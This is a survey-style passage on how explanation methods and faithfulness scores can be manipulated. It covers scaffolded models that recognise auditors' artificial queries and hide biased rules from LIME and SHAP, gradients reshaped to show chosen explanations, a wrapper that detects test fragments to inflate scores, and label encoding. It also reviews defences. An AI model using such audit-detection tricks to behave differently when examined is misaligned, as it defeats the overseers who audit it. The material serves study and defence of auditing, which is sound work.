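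The theorem extends the idea to curved relationships. It assumes that real inputs form a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. An input can change in only d independent directions while staying on this surface, where d is much smaller than the number of input features, D. This assumption is plausible for images, because most combinations of pixel values look like static.

1. Two models that agree everywhere on the surface must also have the same gradient along it. Their gradients in the other D − d directions can differ freely.
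2. Around any real input, choose coordinates y₁, y₂ and so on that measure how far a point lies from the surface in each of these other directions. They are all zero on the surface itself.
3. Define a new model whose output is the old model's output at the corresponding point on the surface, plus v₁y₁ + v₂y₂ + … On the surface the added terms vanish, so the new model gives the same answers as the old one. But its gradient in the direction of y₁ is v₁, which the developer can set to any value.
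4. Do this around every real input and blend the pieces smoothly into one function.
5. Compare the new gradient with the explanation the developer wants. Rescale both so that every component lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The squared error is at most 1 in each of the d directions along the surface and zero in all the others, so its average is at most d/D.

If images with 1,000 pixels varied in only 20 independent ways, the average squared error would be at most 0.02, where 1 is the worst possible. The theorem covers plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. It does not cover LIME or SHAP.

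Anders and colleagues tested whether training can find such a model, since the proof shows only that one exists. They trained image classifiers to reproduce an ordinary model's outputs while producing explanations in the shape of the number 42. On three standard image datasets, accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the explanations of test images had a similarity of around 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical. A single manipulated model produced misleading explanations under all three gradient-based methods tested, including Integrated Gradients, which the theorem does not cover.

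### Keeping only the part of the gradient that data determine

Because the manipulation uses directions that lead off the surface, Anders and colleagues propose removing those directions from the explanation. They project the gradient onto the surface, keeping only the part that describes movement from one realistic input to another.

In the bank's case, this removes the part of the gradient along (0, 0.4, −1), the direction in which taxes stop matching income. The original and manipulated models then get the same explanation, with 0.9 for gender, about 0.086 for income and about 0.034 for taxes, so gender ranks first again. But taxes now get some credit even in the original model, which doesn't use them, because real applicants with higher incomes also pay more tax. Conditional Shapley values have the same drawback.

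In practice nobody knows the surface exactly, so researchers have to estimate it from data. For simple images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the neighbours were too far apart, so they trained a second neural network to learn the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected explanations of the original and manipulated models looked alike. When they trained a model specifically to manipulate the projected explanation, they had much less success than before. They expect the method to be difficult and computationally demanding for large photographs, and they did not test it on text.

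### Checking the answers to the queries

Carmichael and Scheirer defend LIME and SHAP by looking for answers that don't fit their surroundings. The auditor needs a set of real records and the model's answers to them. For each query, the method finds the 15 nearest real records and computes

score = a/(a + b)

where b is the distance to the farthest of these neighbours with the same answer as the query, and a is the distance to the farthest with the opposite answer. If no neighbour has a given answer, its distance counts as infinite. The score is therefore 1 when all neighbours share the query's answer and 0 when none does. A scaffolded model should produce many low scores, because its harmless rule answers the queries and its biased rule answered the neighbours.

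The method decides whether a model has a scaffold by comparing the scores of the queries with those of real records it has set aside. A larger gap is stronger evidence of a scaffold. Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on the same three datasets and found cut-offs that separated all the scaffolded models from the others. Any cut-off from 0.00 to 0.12 worked for SHAP, but only those between 0.11 and 0.12 worked for LIME.

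The LIME result is weaker than "detected every attack" suggests. The COMPAS model without a scaffold had a gap of 0.11, and the scaffolded models for Communities and Crime had a gap of 0.12. Over ten repetitions, each gap had a standard deviation of about 0.01, as large as the difference between them. Carmichael and Scheirer also found the range by looking at the results, so an auditor with a new dataset would not know where to put the cut-off. The margin is much wider for SHAP, and they attribute this to its more realistic queries.

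A second procedure corrects the explanation by discarding queries with low scores and generating new ones until it has enough. On COMPAS, race reappeared in both LIME's and SHAP's explanations. The procedure partly failed only on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where LIME ranked the sensitive column second more often but still did not rank it first. The audit could still flag that model as suspicious.

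Discarding surprising answers is risky because a model without a scaffold can also change its answer abruptly between similar records. The repair hardly altered the explanations of such models, but the ones tested were rules based on a single column, so this is little evidence about complicated models. Carmichael and Scheirer also note that real records may be hard to collect, and that a company may charge for queries or notice a sudden flood of them. They did not consider a company that uses its scaffold only some of the time.

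They also describe earlier defences that make the queries more realistic. Neighborhood SHAP compares each record with similar ones instead of the whole population. CLIME excludes impossible records, but someone who knows the subject has to write the constraints by hand.

### Multiplying LIME and SHAP

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried a much simpler defence. They multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, hoping to combine LIME's resistance to poor detectors with SHAP's gradual decline against good ones. They first repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly the same curves as Slack and colleagues. LIME failed abruptly once the detector's F1 score passed about 0.75, while SHAP declined slowly from about 0.5. The product identified race in more than 80% of cases until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME.

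However, they tested the product only against detectors built for LIME or for SHAP. They concede that this makes the comparison with the two original methods unfair, because nobody had built a detector for the product. They also did not check how well the product explains models that were not built to deceive.

A more basic problem with multiplying is that if LIME gives race a coefficient of 0, as it did for the COMPAS defendant above, the product is 0 whatever the SHAP value is. If SHAP also gives the decoy a value near 0, both products are close to 0 and the ranking means little. Chauhan and colleagues chose multiplication partly because they took SHAP values to lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative, and two negative values give a positive product. Reporting the LIME and SHAP results side by side instead would show the auditor that they disagree, which is itself a warning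 sign.

### Explaining decisions without new queries

A detector can only react to the queries it receives. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) avoid queries altogether in *Rule of Thumb*, which explains a model from decisions it has already made on real inputs. They fit a formula that predicts the model's output from any subset J of the features:

C(x) ≈ F(G + the sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over the features j in J)

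Here C(x) is the model's decision, G is the best guess when we know nothing about the input, and F converts the total into a probability. The importance of feature j is fⱼ(xⱼ), the amount we should revise our guess when we learn that the feature has the value xⱼ. The method hides a random selection of features at each fitting step so that the formula also works with incomplete information.

Rawal and colleagues rebuilt the scaffolded models for the same three datasets and ran ten experiments, using one or two decoys and models aimed at either LIME or SHAP. Their method ranked the sensitive column first on more than 89% of records in every experiment, and on all records in six. LIME and SHAP did so on at most 5% of records in all but one experiment. SHAP did better in the original study, where it ranked the sensitive column first on 16% of COMPAS records with one decoy and 33% with two.

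The test was easy for a method of this kind. On real records the models decide almost entirely by race or gender, so a simple table of decisions by that attribute would also have exposed them. The experiments confirm that a scaffold has no effect on someone who never sends artificial records, but they don't show how well the method would work on a model that combines many features in complicated ways. A sum of separate contributions cannot represent a rule such as "approve if exactly one of two conditions holds", where neither condition may predict the decision on its own.

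The method also measures something different from what LIME and SHAP try to measure. Rawal and colleagues state that it makes no causal assumptions and relies on observation alone. In the example of the model with two identical features, the ignored feature predicts the output just as well as the one the model uses, so both would get the same importance. The method can also score features that the model never received. In a test with a language model that sorted résumés, they included the candidates' race, gender and political orientation in the explanation, though the model had seen only the résumé summaries. All three had negligible scores. A large score for race would have shown an association between race and the decisions, but not that the model had used race.

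For many audits that is enough, and sometimes nothing else is possible. Rawal and colleagues reanalysed data that journalists at *The Markup* had collected from Amazon's product rankings, a system that outsiders cannot query at will. The journalists had trained a substitute model on the data and used SHAP to explain the substitute. When Rawal and colleagues swapped in other, similarly accurate substitutes, SHAP's explanations changed. Using their own method, which needs no substitute, they found that being sold by Amazon was an important predictor of a product's rank, which the explanations of the substitutes had not shown.

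Even a method that uses only real inputs relies on the outputs it receives being genuine. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes attacks that make SHAP explanations misleading by altering a model's outputs, without having to recognise unrealistic queries.

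## How faithfulness scores can be raised without better explanations

Scaffolded models change the explanation that an auditor sees. A similar trick instead raises the explanation's score. Researchers rank explanation methods by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which both depend on the model's confidence on fragments of text. Ordinary training does little to determine that confidence, so Hsia and colleagues were able to push both scores close to their maximum while barely changing the model's predictions or the highlighted words.

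### A wrapper that recognises the test

They put a wrapper around an ordinary text classifier. A detector first decides whether the incoming text is a full text, the highlighted words alone, or the remainder without them. For a fragment, it also guesses which label the classifier gave the full text. The wrapper then sets the confidence:

- For a full text, it returns the original classifier's answer.
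- For the highlighted words of a text with label y, it returns a confidence of 1 in y.
- For the remainder of a text with label y, it returns a confidence of 0 in y.

To train the detector, Hsia and colleagues ran the explanation method on every training text and added the highlighted words and the remaining words as separate examples. Each combination of classifier and explanation method needs its own detector.

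For the review "I like this movie. The acting is great.", the wrapper has this effect:

| Input | Confidence in "positive", original | Confidence in "positive", wrapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full review | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Highlighted words | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Remainder | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Comprehensiveness rises from 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 to 0.7 − 0.0 = 0.7, and sufficiency rises from 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 to 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. The classifier still rates the review positive with 0.7 confidence, and the explanation highlights the same words.

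The two new scores add up to 1, which is the most they can reach. In the notation used earlier:

sufficiency + comprehensiveness = [f(ŷ | e) − f(ŷ | x)] + [f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x∖e)] = f(ŷ | e) − f(ŷ | x∖e)

The difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. The confidence on the full text cancels out, so the combined score depends only on the model's responses to two fragments, and the wrapper controls both.

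### How far the scores rose

Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on five ERASER datasets with the small language model BERT, highlighting the top 10% of each text. One of the explanation methods, attention, highlights the words that the network gives the most weight. The table shows results for film reviews (Movies) and yes/no questions (BoolQ).

| Dataset and method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Combined score, original | Combined score, wrapped |
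| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movies, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Movies, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 out of 100 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ. Most of the gain on Movies was in comprehensiveness because sufficiency had little room to rise. The original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the highlighted words, and 77.7% confident when it saw only the other words.

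The claim that the explanations stay the same depends on the detector recognising full texts, which it did 99% of the time. This supports the claim well for attention, whose weights come from running the classifier on the full text. The support is weaker for LIME, which builds its explanation from shortened texts that the detector could mistake for test fragments. LIME's explanation is certain to stay the same only if LIME queries the original classifier directly.

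Hsia and colleagues also used randomly chosen words as explanations. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, random words with the wrapper reached a combined score of 0.47, while the best method without it scored 0.11. The paper also reports a score of 0.77 for random words with the wrapper on both Movies and BoolQ, compared with 0.37 and 0.16 for LIME without it. The Movies score is probably a misprint of the BoolQ one. The paper's figures for random words are identical on the two datasets, including a sufficiency of 0.12, but its other figures put the classifier's confidence on full film reviews at about 0.99, which would limit sufficiency on Movies to about 0.01.

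The scores are arguably accurate, because the wrapped classifier's confidence in the label does fall to zero when the highlighted words are removed. That is a true statement about the function, as is the marginal Shapley value of a feature. But people read a high score as evidence about why the classifier rated the full review positive, and the wrapper didn't change those reasons.

### Label encoding and EVAL-X

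Another way to score highlights is to test whether someone who saw only those words could work out the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that this test also has a loophole when a method trains two networks together. The selector reads the whole input and picks a few features, and the predictor has to name the label from those features alone. Training rewards correct predictions even if the selector classifies the input itself and signals the label through its choice of features, which is called label encoding. For example, the selector could highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one, and the predictor would soon learn which label each punctuation mark stands for.

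Jethani and colleagues trained one such method, L2X, on images of handwritten digits and let it select only one of the 784 pixels in each image. The predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image. The position of the selected pixel can easily encode which of the ten digits is the answer, even though the pixel's brightness gives little information about the digit.

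Their remedy, EVAL-X, replaces the predictor with a separate evaluator:

1. Take the training inputs with their true labels and hide each feature with probability ½.
2. Train the evaluator to predict the label from the features that remain.
3. Give the evaluator only the features that the explanation method picked, and measure its accuracy.

Features are hidden at random during training, so the positions of the hidden features carry no information about the label, and the evaluator has no code to learn. If a model were instead retrained on the selected features, it could learn the code from those features.

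Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. A similar method, INVASE, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid encoding, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%, but it had an advantage because its training uses the same random hiding as the evaluator's. Two radiologists also ranked REAL-X's highlights best on 50 chest X-rays, though their ranking measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

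EVAL-X only partly avoids unrealistic inputs. Hiding each of 784 pixels with probability ½ during training leaves about 392 visible, and practically never just one, so the evaluator still has to extrapolate when it is given only one pixel. EVAL-X also never runs the model being explained. It measures how well the highlighted features predict the true label, which is an association in the data. If the evaluator is trained on the model's outputs instead of the true labels, it still measures an association.

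### Highlights that pass EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues found two ways to get a high EVAL-X score from explanations that use nothing about the classifier except its final answer. The simpler one divides how often each word appears in training texts with the predicted label by how often it appears in the other training texts, then highlights the words in the review with the highest ratios. If the classifier rates a review negative, the explanation highlights the words in it that are most typical of negative reviews.

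On Movies, the classifier was right 92.5% of the time. The preprint by Hsia and colleagues gives the evaluator's accuracy for different numbers of highlighted tokens:

| Tokens highlighted | Evaluator's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Hsia and colleagues count an explanation as caught if accuracy drops by more than 10 points, a cut-off they chose themselves. By this cut-off, EVAL-X catches the one-token version. The drop for the ten-token version is just under 10 points, and since accuracy varied between evaluators with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, some of them would have caught it. With 20 or more tokens, the drop is well under 10 points.

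The other method needs access to the evaluator. It tries tokens until it finds one for which the evaluator gives the predicted label, so a single token is enough to match the classifier's accuracy. For cases without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four substitute evaluators and took a majority vote. This worked less well, with 80.0% accuracy for ten tokens, 83.0% for 50 and 91.0% for 100.

The word-counting method passes because its highlights are evidence about the label, which is what EVAL-X measures, but they can still explain the prediction poorly. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example close to "The movie was not great, but the day was terrible." A classifier may rate the film negatively because of "not great", while the explanation highlights "terrible", which is more typical of negative reviews but describes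 the day.

Puli and colleagues also define encoding precisely. Let v be the set of highlighted positions and a the values found there. An explanation encodes if, for some highlights that it actually produces,

P(label | values at v are a, and the method chose v) ≠ P(label | values at v are a)

In the punctuation example, knowing that a review contains a comma barely helps to predict its label, but knowing that the method chose the comma is enough to determine the label. Puli and colleagues prove that if the EVAL-X score is the average log-probability that the evaluator gives the true label, an explanation with the best possible score never encodes. This partly answers Hsia and colleagues, but explanations usually have to be short, and a short one may not be able to reach the best score.

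Puli and colleagues demonstrate the problem on images with a colour on the left and two animal photographs on the right. The colour determines which photograph decides the label. Showing the colour and the relevant photograph scores −0.34, where closer to zero is better. If the explanation can show only one part of the image, checking the colour and then showing just the relevant photograph scores −0.41, and always showing the same photograph scores −0.61. The −0.41 explanation encodes, because its choice of photograph depends on a colour that it hides. They think it should rank below the −0.61 explanation, and they propose a score that does this by penalising encoding. That ranking seems too strict, since always showing the same photograph is often no help, but a user of the −0.41 explanation would wrongly conclude that the colour did not matter.

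### Misleading scores without cheating

REAL-X was designed to prevent encoding, but when Puli and colleagues ran it on these images, it hid the colour in the same way on every image. They also asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge the sentiment of invented reviews and select every word it had relied on. Each review had one adjective describing the writer's day and one describing a film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. In more than 70% of cases, Llama selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which one applied. The reviews follow two fixed templates, so the percentage is weak evidence about ordinary text, but nobody had trained Llama to do well on an explanation score.

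Sufficiency scores can also be misleading on an unmodified model. In Feng and colleagues' question about Tesla, highlighting only "did" would give a sufficiency of 0.13, because the model was more confident when given that word alone than when given the full question. Highlighting the entire question always gives a score of 0.

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, found similar problems with graph neural networks. These models classify networks of connected points, such as molecules, in which atoms are the points and bonds are the connections, or edges. An explanation gives each edge a weight for its importance. The usual faithfulness score runs the model on the weighted graph and checks how little its output changes:

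faithfulness = 1 − average of |p(y | explanation) − p(y | full graph)|

Amara and colleagues compared explanation methods against random weights, the correct explanation, and the inverse of the correct explanation, which gives high weights to the edges that do not matter. Random weights scored highest on BA-2Motifs, an artificial dataset, and the inverse scored highest on MNISTbin, which represents handwritten digits as graphs. The correct explanation scored only about 0.5 on most datasets.

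Amara and colleagues kept only the ten most important edges from each method but used the full set of weights for the random, correct and inverse explanations, so this result does not mean that the methods were worse than chance. The correct explanation for MNISTbin covers about a quarter of the edges, so its inverse keeps most of the graph, which will often be enough to produce nearly the same output as the full graph. An explanation that gives every edge full weight would score a perfect 1. The score is therefore hard to interpret unless the explanations being compared keep similar amounts of the graph.

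Unfamiliar inputs also distort the results. On BA-HouseGrid, another artificial dataset, accuracy fell when Amara and colleagues removed edges that were irrelevant to the label. The fall disappeared after they trained the model further on the reduced graphs, so it must have come from the graphs' unfamiliar shape, not lost information.

### Would anyone do this in practice?

Few researchers would submit a wrapped classifier to a benchmark in good faith, and anyone who read the code would notice the wrapper. A benchmark could also rule out wrappers by requiring every explanation method to explain the same fixed model. Under this rule the scores keep some value, and LIME's higher score than randomly chosen words in DeYoung and colleagues' comparison remains evidence for LIME.

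Hsia and colleagues reply that a benchmark should encourage people to optimise its score within the rules. Reducing errors on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, required real progress in computer vision, but a method can raise sufficiency or comprehensiveness scores without improving its explanations. Keeping the model fixed does not fully solve this, because a method can still search for the words that score best and may well choose fragments like "did".

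If developers can also train the model, they may raise its scores without meaning to. Training on shortened texts should raise sufficiency if done as Hase and colleagues did, and lower it if done as Feng and colleagues did. Neither should affect ordinary accuracy much. L2X is the clearest example, because its training objective produced a code for the digits that nobody had designed. The reply is therefore convincing when people train or select methods by their score, but weaker for a single comparison on a model that nobody has tuned for the test.

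The wrapper works only if the detector can distinguish fragments from full texts. Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail if the altered texts looked like ordinary ones.

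## Making realistic input changes and checking that they are realistic

A test input that more closely resembles ordinary inputs is harder for a wrapper or scaffold to detect, and the model's output on it better reflects what the model learned in training. Producing such inputs can take no preparation, as when deleting a word, but some tests require training a thousand new models.

### Deleting and masking

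A program can delete a word by cutting it out and closing the gap, putting a mask marker in its place, replacing its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) with zeros, or leaving the text alone and blocking the network's attention to the word. Hase and colleagues compared these four methods with a fifth, in which a second language model fills the gap. They trained the small language models BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets with ten random seeds. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured accuracy, which should drop more when the inputs are less realistic.

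Blocking attention and inserting a mask marker worked best. For BERT on short film reviews, zeros were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask marker. Filling the gaps with a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is odd for a method meant to produce natural text, but the comparison was uneven. *Supplement to "The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods"* reports that the other methods used a majority vote over ten random deletions per text, while filling had only one attempt because it was more than ten times slower. The language model may also fill the gap in "The acting is ___" with "terrible". Accuracy then falls because the meaning has changed, even though the text is realistic.

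The mask marker probably worked well because BERT was trained to predict masked words. A model trained to predict the next word has not been trained on masked text, so the best way to delete words depends on the model.

### Using real neighbours

An input taken from real data is certain to be realistic. To test whether retirement affects a loan decision, an auditor can look for pairs of real applicants who match in everything, including age and income, except whether they are retired, and compare the model's outputs. This needs only a search through the data, and a scaffold that detects unrealistic inputs will not find any.

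However, exact matches hardly exist in a table with many columns, so the auditor has to accept near matches, and the remaining differences may affect the output. Averaging over many pairs doesn't necessarily cancel these differences out. For example, if the auditor matches applicants within ten-year age groups, the retired applicants in each group will tend to be older, so the comparison will mix the effect of age with that of retirement. The problem is worse for text, because two real reviews almost never differ in just one word. Real neighbours are therefore most useful for tables with few columns and many rows, though researchers also use them to test language models' self-explanations.

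### Filling the gap in an image

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint parts of a photograph. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "husky" and its second choice is "wolf".

1. Divide the photograph into small patches and select the 10% that the explanation ranks as most important.
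2. Have Stable Diffusion repaint those patches with "wolf" as the prompt.
3. Run the classifier on the result, and count a success only if it now answers "wolf".
4. Repeat with 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the patches. Beyond 50%, the generator often simply adds a second object.

Requiring the changed input to produce one particular answer excludes accidental changes. After deletion or blurring, classifiers sometimes gave answers like "jigsaw puzzle", which would count in the explanation's favour if any change of answer were accepted.

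Cohen and colleagues measured how well each test separated explanation methods from randomly chosen pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the image classifier VGG, repainting scored 0.55 and the next best test, blurring, scored 0.42. For ViT, a newer type of network, blurring scored 0.59 and repainting 0.57. A test can separate the methods from random pixels well and still rank the methods incorrectly. The older tests ranked SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, first for three of the four networks, while repainting ranked other methods higher. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad benefits from highlighting scattered pixels, since deleting these produces strange images. But Stable Diffusion also handles scattered pixels poorly, which is why they used patches. Their own test may therefore underrate SmoothGrad.

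The generator also has to produce recognisable images for the labels. Cohen and colleagues generated 20 images for each label and kept the label only if the classifier recognised at least half of them. For VGG, this left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The method would probably work less well on specialised images such as X-rays.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) raises two objections to filling image regions with generated content. First, an image that looks plausible to people may still be unlike the training data. Second, repainting a feature replaces it with something else instead of removing it. The second objection matters less if the claim is about replacement, such as "The classifier would answer 'wolf' if this region looked like a wolf."

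### Having a language model rewrite the text

For text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, train a language model as an editor. Each training example consists of a text with 5% to 50% of its tokens masked, its label, and then the original text. The editor learns to restore a text that fits the label. The test then has four steps:

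1. Run the model under study on a text and note its second most likely label.
2. Mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest.
3. Give the editor the masked text and the second label, and run the model on the editor's new text.
4. If the answer has not changed to the second label, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

An attribution method does well if the editor needs to replace few tokens. For "The acting is great", masking "great" lets the editor reverse the sentiment by writing "The acting is awful", which would be hard to do by masking only "The".

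To check realism, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how improbable 200 original sentences were according to the model under study, and set a limit that only 1% of them exceeded. The table shows how many changed texts exceeded the limit when one gradient-based method chose which tokens to change. Both models are versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned on film reviews and the other a general instruction-following model.

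| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | General model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editor (Pythia-1.4B) | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Editor (GPT-J-6B) | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Tokens deleted | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Attention blocked | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Mask marker | 0.0% | 94.8% |

For the general model, the mask marker and blocked attention were the worst choices, although they had been the best for BERT. The low numbers in the fine-tuned column are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to damaged text, but the numbers may only mean that a fine-tuned model is a poor measure of realism. A review full of mask markers is equally unnatural whichever model processes it, and they cite research showing that fine-tuning makes models worse at recognising unusual text. Using a separate language model would be a safer way to measure realism.

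On film reviews, the editor had to replace an average of 33.5% of the fine-tuned model's input when the gradient-based method chose the tokens, 44.1% when a version of SHAP chose them, and 44.6% when they were chosen at random. Integrated Gradients did no better than random choice either, at 45.7%, but it used only five steps along its line, which may be too few for a good estimate. For the general model on news articles, no method consistently beat random choice.

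These results depend on the editor's skill as well as on the attributions. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor might change the label by exploiting a shortcut in the model. For example, if the model treats any mention of "refund" as negative, an editor could change the label by putting that word in any gap, and the test would provide little information about the original words.

### Retraining on the changed inputs

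Another approach leaves the inputs strange and makes the model familiar with them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the most important pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
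3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times to average out chance differences between models.
4. Repeat with other percentages. The faster accuracy falls, the better the explanation method.

Their main evidence for retraining comes from an experiment that replaced randomly chosen pixels. An ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced 90% of the pixels in each image, but a model retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original model failed because they looked unfamiliar.

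Three common methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than random choice under ROAR. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy gradient estimates, clearly beat random choice.

One objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model rather than the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. Unchanged accuracy is much weaker evidence that the pixels were uninformative to the original model. In the example of the model with two identical features, a correct explanation names the first feature, because the model returns it. If we remove that feature from all the data, a new model learns to use the second and still makes no mistakes, so ROAR would give the correct explanation the worst possible score. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on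 image explanations, likewise describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset.

Hooker and colleagues' test on artificial data shows the same difference. They created 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features. They regard this as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features contained the same underlying source of noise, so a linear model could use the twelve uninformative features to cancel noise in the other four. The original model would generally have relied on those twelve features, and the early drop in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected this. ROAR identified the features that carry information about the label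 rather than the features the original model relied on.

### Masks that reveal the label

Retraining also lets a model learn from where pixels were removed. Suppose a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and a good explanation highlights the object. Removing the highlighted pixels leaves a grey patch on the same side, so a retrained model can use the patch to classify the image correctly. Accuracy does not fall, so the explanation scores poorly on ROAR.

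Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured the problem on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They trained a network on the masks alone, which show only where pixels were removed. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs. The same leak let L2X signal a digit through the position of one pixel.

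Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the altered image, and let I(A; B) be the amount of information that A gives about B. Rong and colleagues show that

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side largely determines the accuracy of a retrained model. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the information that the remaining pixels add once we know the mask. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would still add once we have seen the altered image. If the gaps are clearly visible, the third term is zero, so nothing offsets the second. If nobody can tell where the gaps are, the last two terms roughly cancel.

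Rong and colleagues therefore try to hide the gaps. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones, and add a little random noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve for all the missing values together.

The new filling made the results much more consistent. A good explanation should do well whether we remove the most important pixels first or the least important first. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, the two orders produced unrelated rankings of eight explanation methods, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84.

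They concluded that retraining was no longer necessary, and called the version without it ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took 33 seconds per explanation method instead of 3,903, and it tests the original model rather than a retrained one, which removes the main objection to ROAR. Consistent rankings can still be wrong. Also, a large gap filled with averages becomes a smooth blur that few photographs contain. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), which proposes another variant, points out that the filling relies on properties of images and so cannot be used for other data.

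### Recent work on retraining tests

Hiding the gaps does not remove every bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the explanations before running the tests. Blurring cannot add information about the model because it uses none, yet one kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78.

This seems to be because both tests favour compact masks. Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds and retrained the model, which then reached 71% accuracy. When they instead removed a random rectangle of the same size, accuracy was 28%, because a rectangle can hide a whole bird while scattered pixels leave its outline visible. Neither mask depended on the model. Blurred explanations may still be better in some respects, since blurring can average out noise, but a higher score is not enough to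 show that they are.

They also give a simple example in which two coins are flipped independently and the label is the result of the first. If a model uses the second coin, a faithful explanation will point to that coin, but the label can still be determined from the first coin after the second is removed. An explanation that always points to the first coin gets a better score, even though it contains no information about the model.

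*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) offers a different reason why ROAR rates respected methods below random choice. Many attribution methods give negative numbers to features that count against the predicted label. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest numbers first, so those with strongly negative numbers remain in the image. These can belong to the object itself. For example, if part of a kite counts towards the label "kite" but more strongly towards "parachute", it can receive a negative number for "kite". A retrained model can then recognise the kite from that part.

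Their remedy is to keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so that higher accuracy means a better explanation. They also replace retraining with fine-tuning, which starts from the model being explained. The version that needs the least compute changes only the last layer, so it leaves most of the original model intact and runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. Integrated Gradients did worse than random under ROAR on three small datasets but came first on all three under the new tests.

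Cai and colleagues take that result as evidence that their tests work, because they expected Integrated Gradients to score best on theoretical grounds. This is somewhat circular, since a benchmark should be able to contradict such expectations. The new tests did contradict them on ImageNet, where Integrated Gradients performed well on one network but barely better than random on another. A more serious concern is that the shape of the kept region can also reveal the label. This leak lowers an explanation's score in ROAR but would raise it in these tests. Fine-tuning only the last layer probably limits the leak without ruling it out.

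### Training the model on masked inputs from the start

Hase and colleagues think it is clear what causes a drop in a single trained model's confidence. Asking what the model would have answered if the altered input had been familiar amounts to asking about a different model, trained on different data.

Hase and colleagues object that on unfamiliar inputs, an attribution partly reflects the random seed and the model's prior, meaning the tendencies its design gives it before training. Readers then misunderstand what the explanation conveys, a problem Hase and colleagues call social misalignment. Scores such as sufficiency have the same problem.

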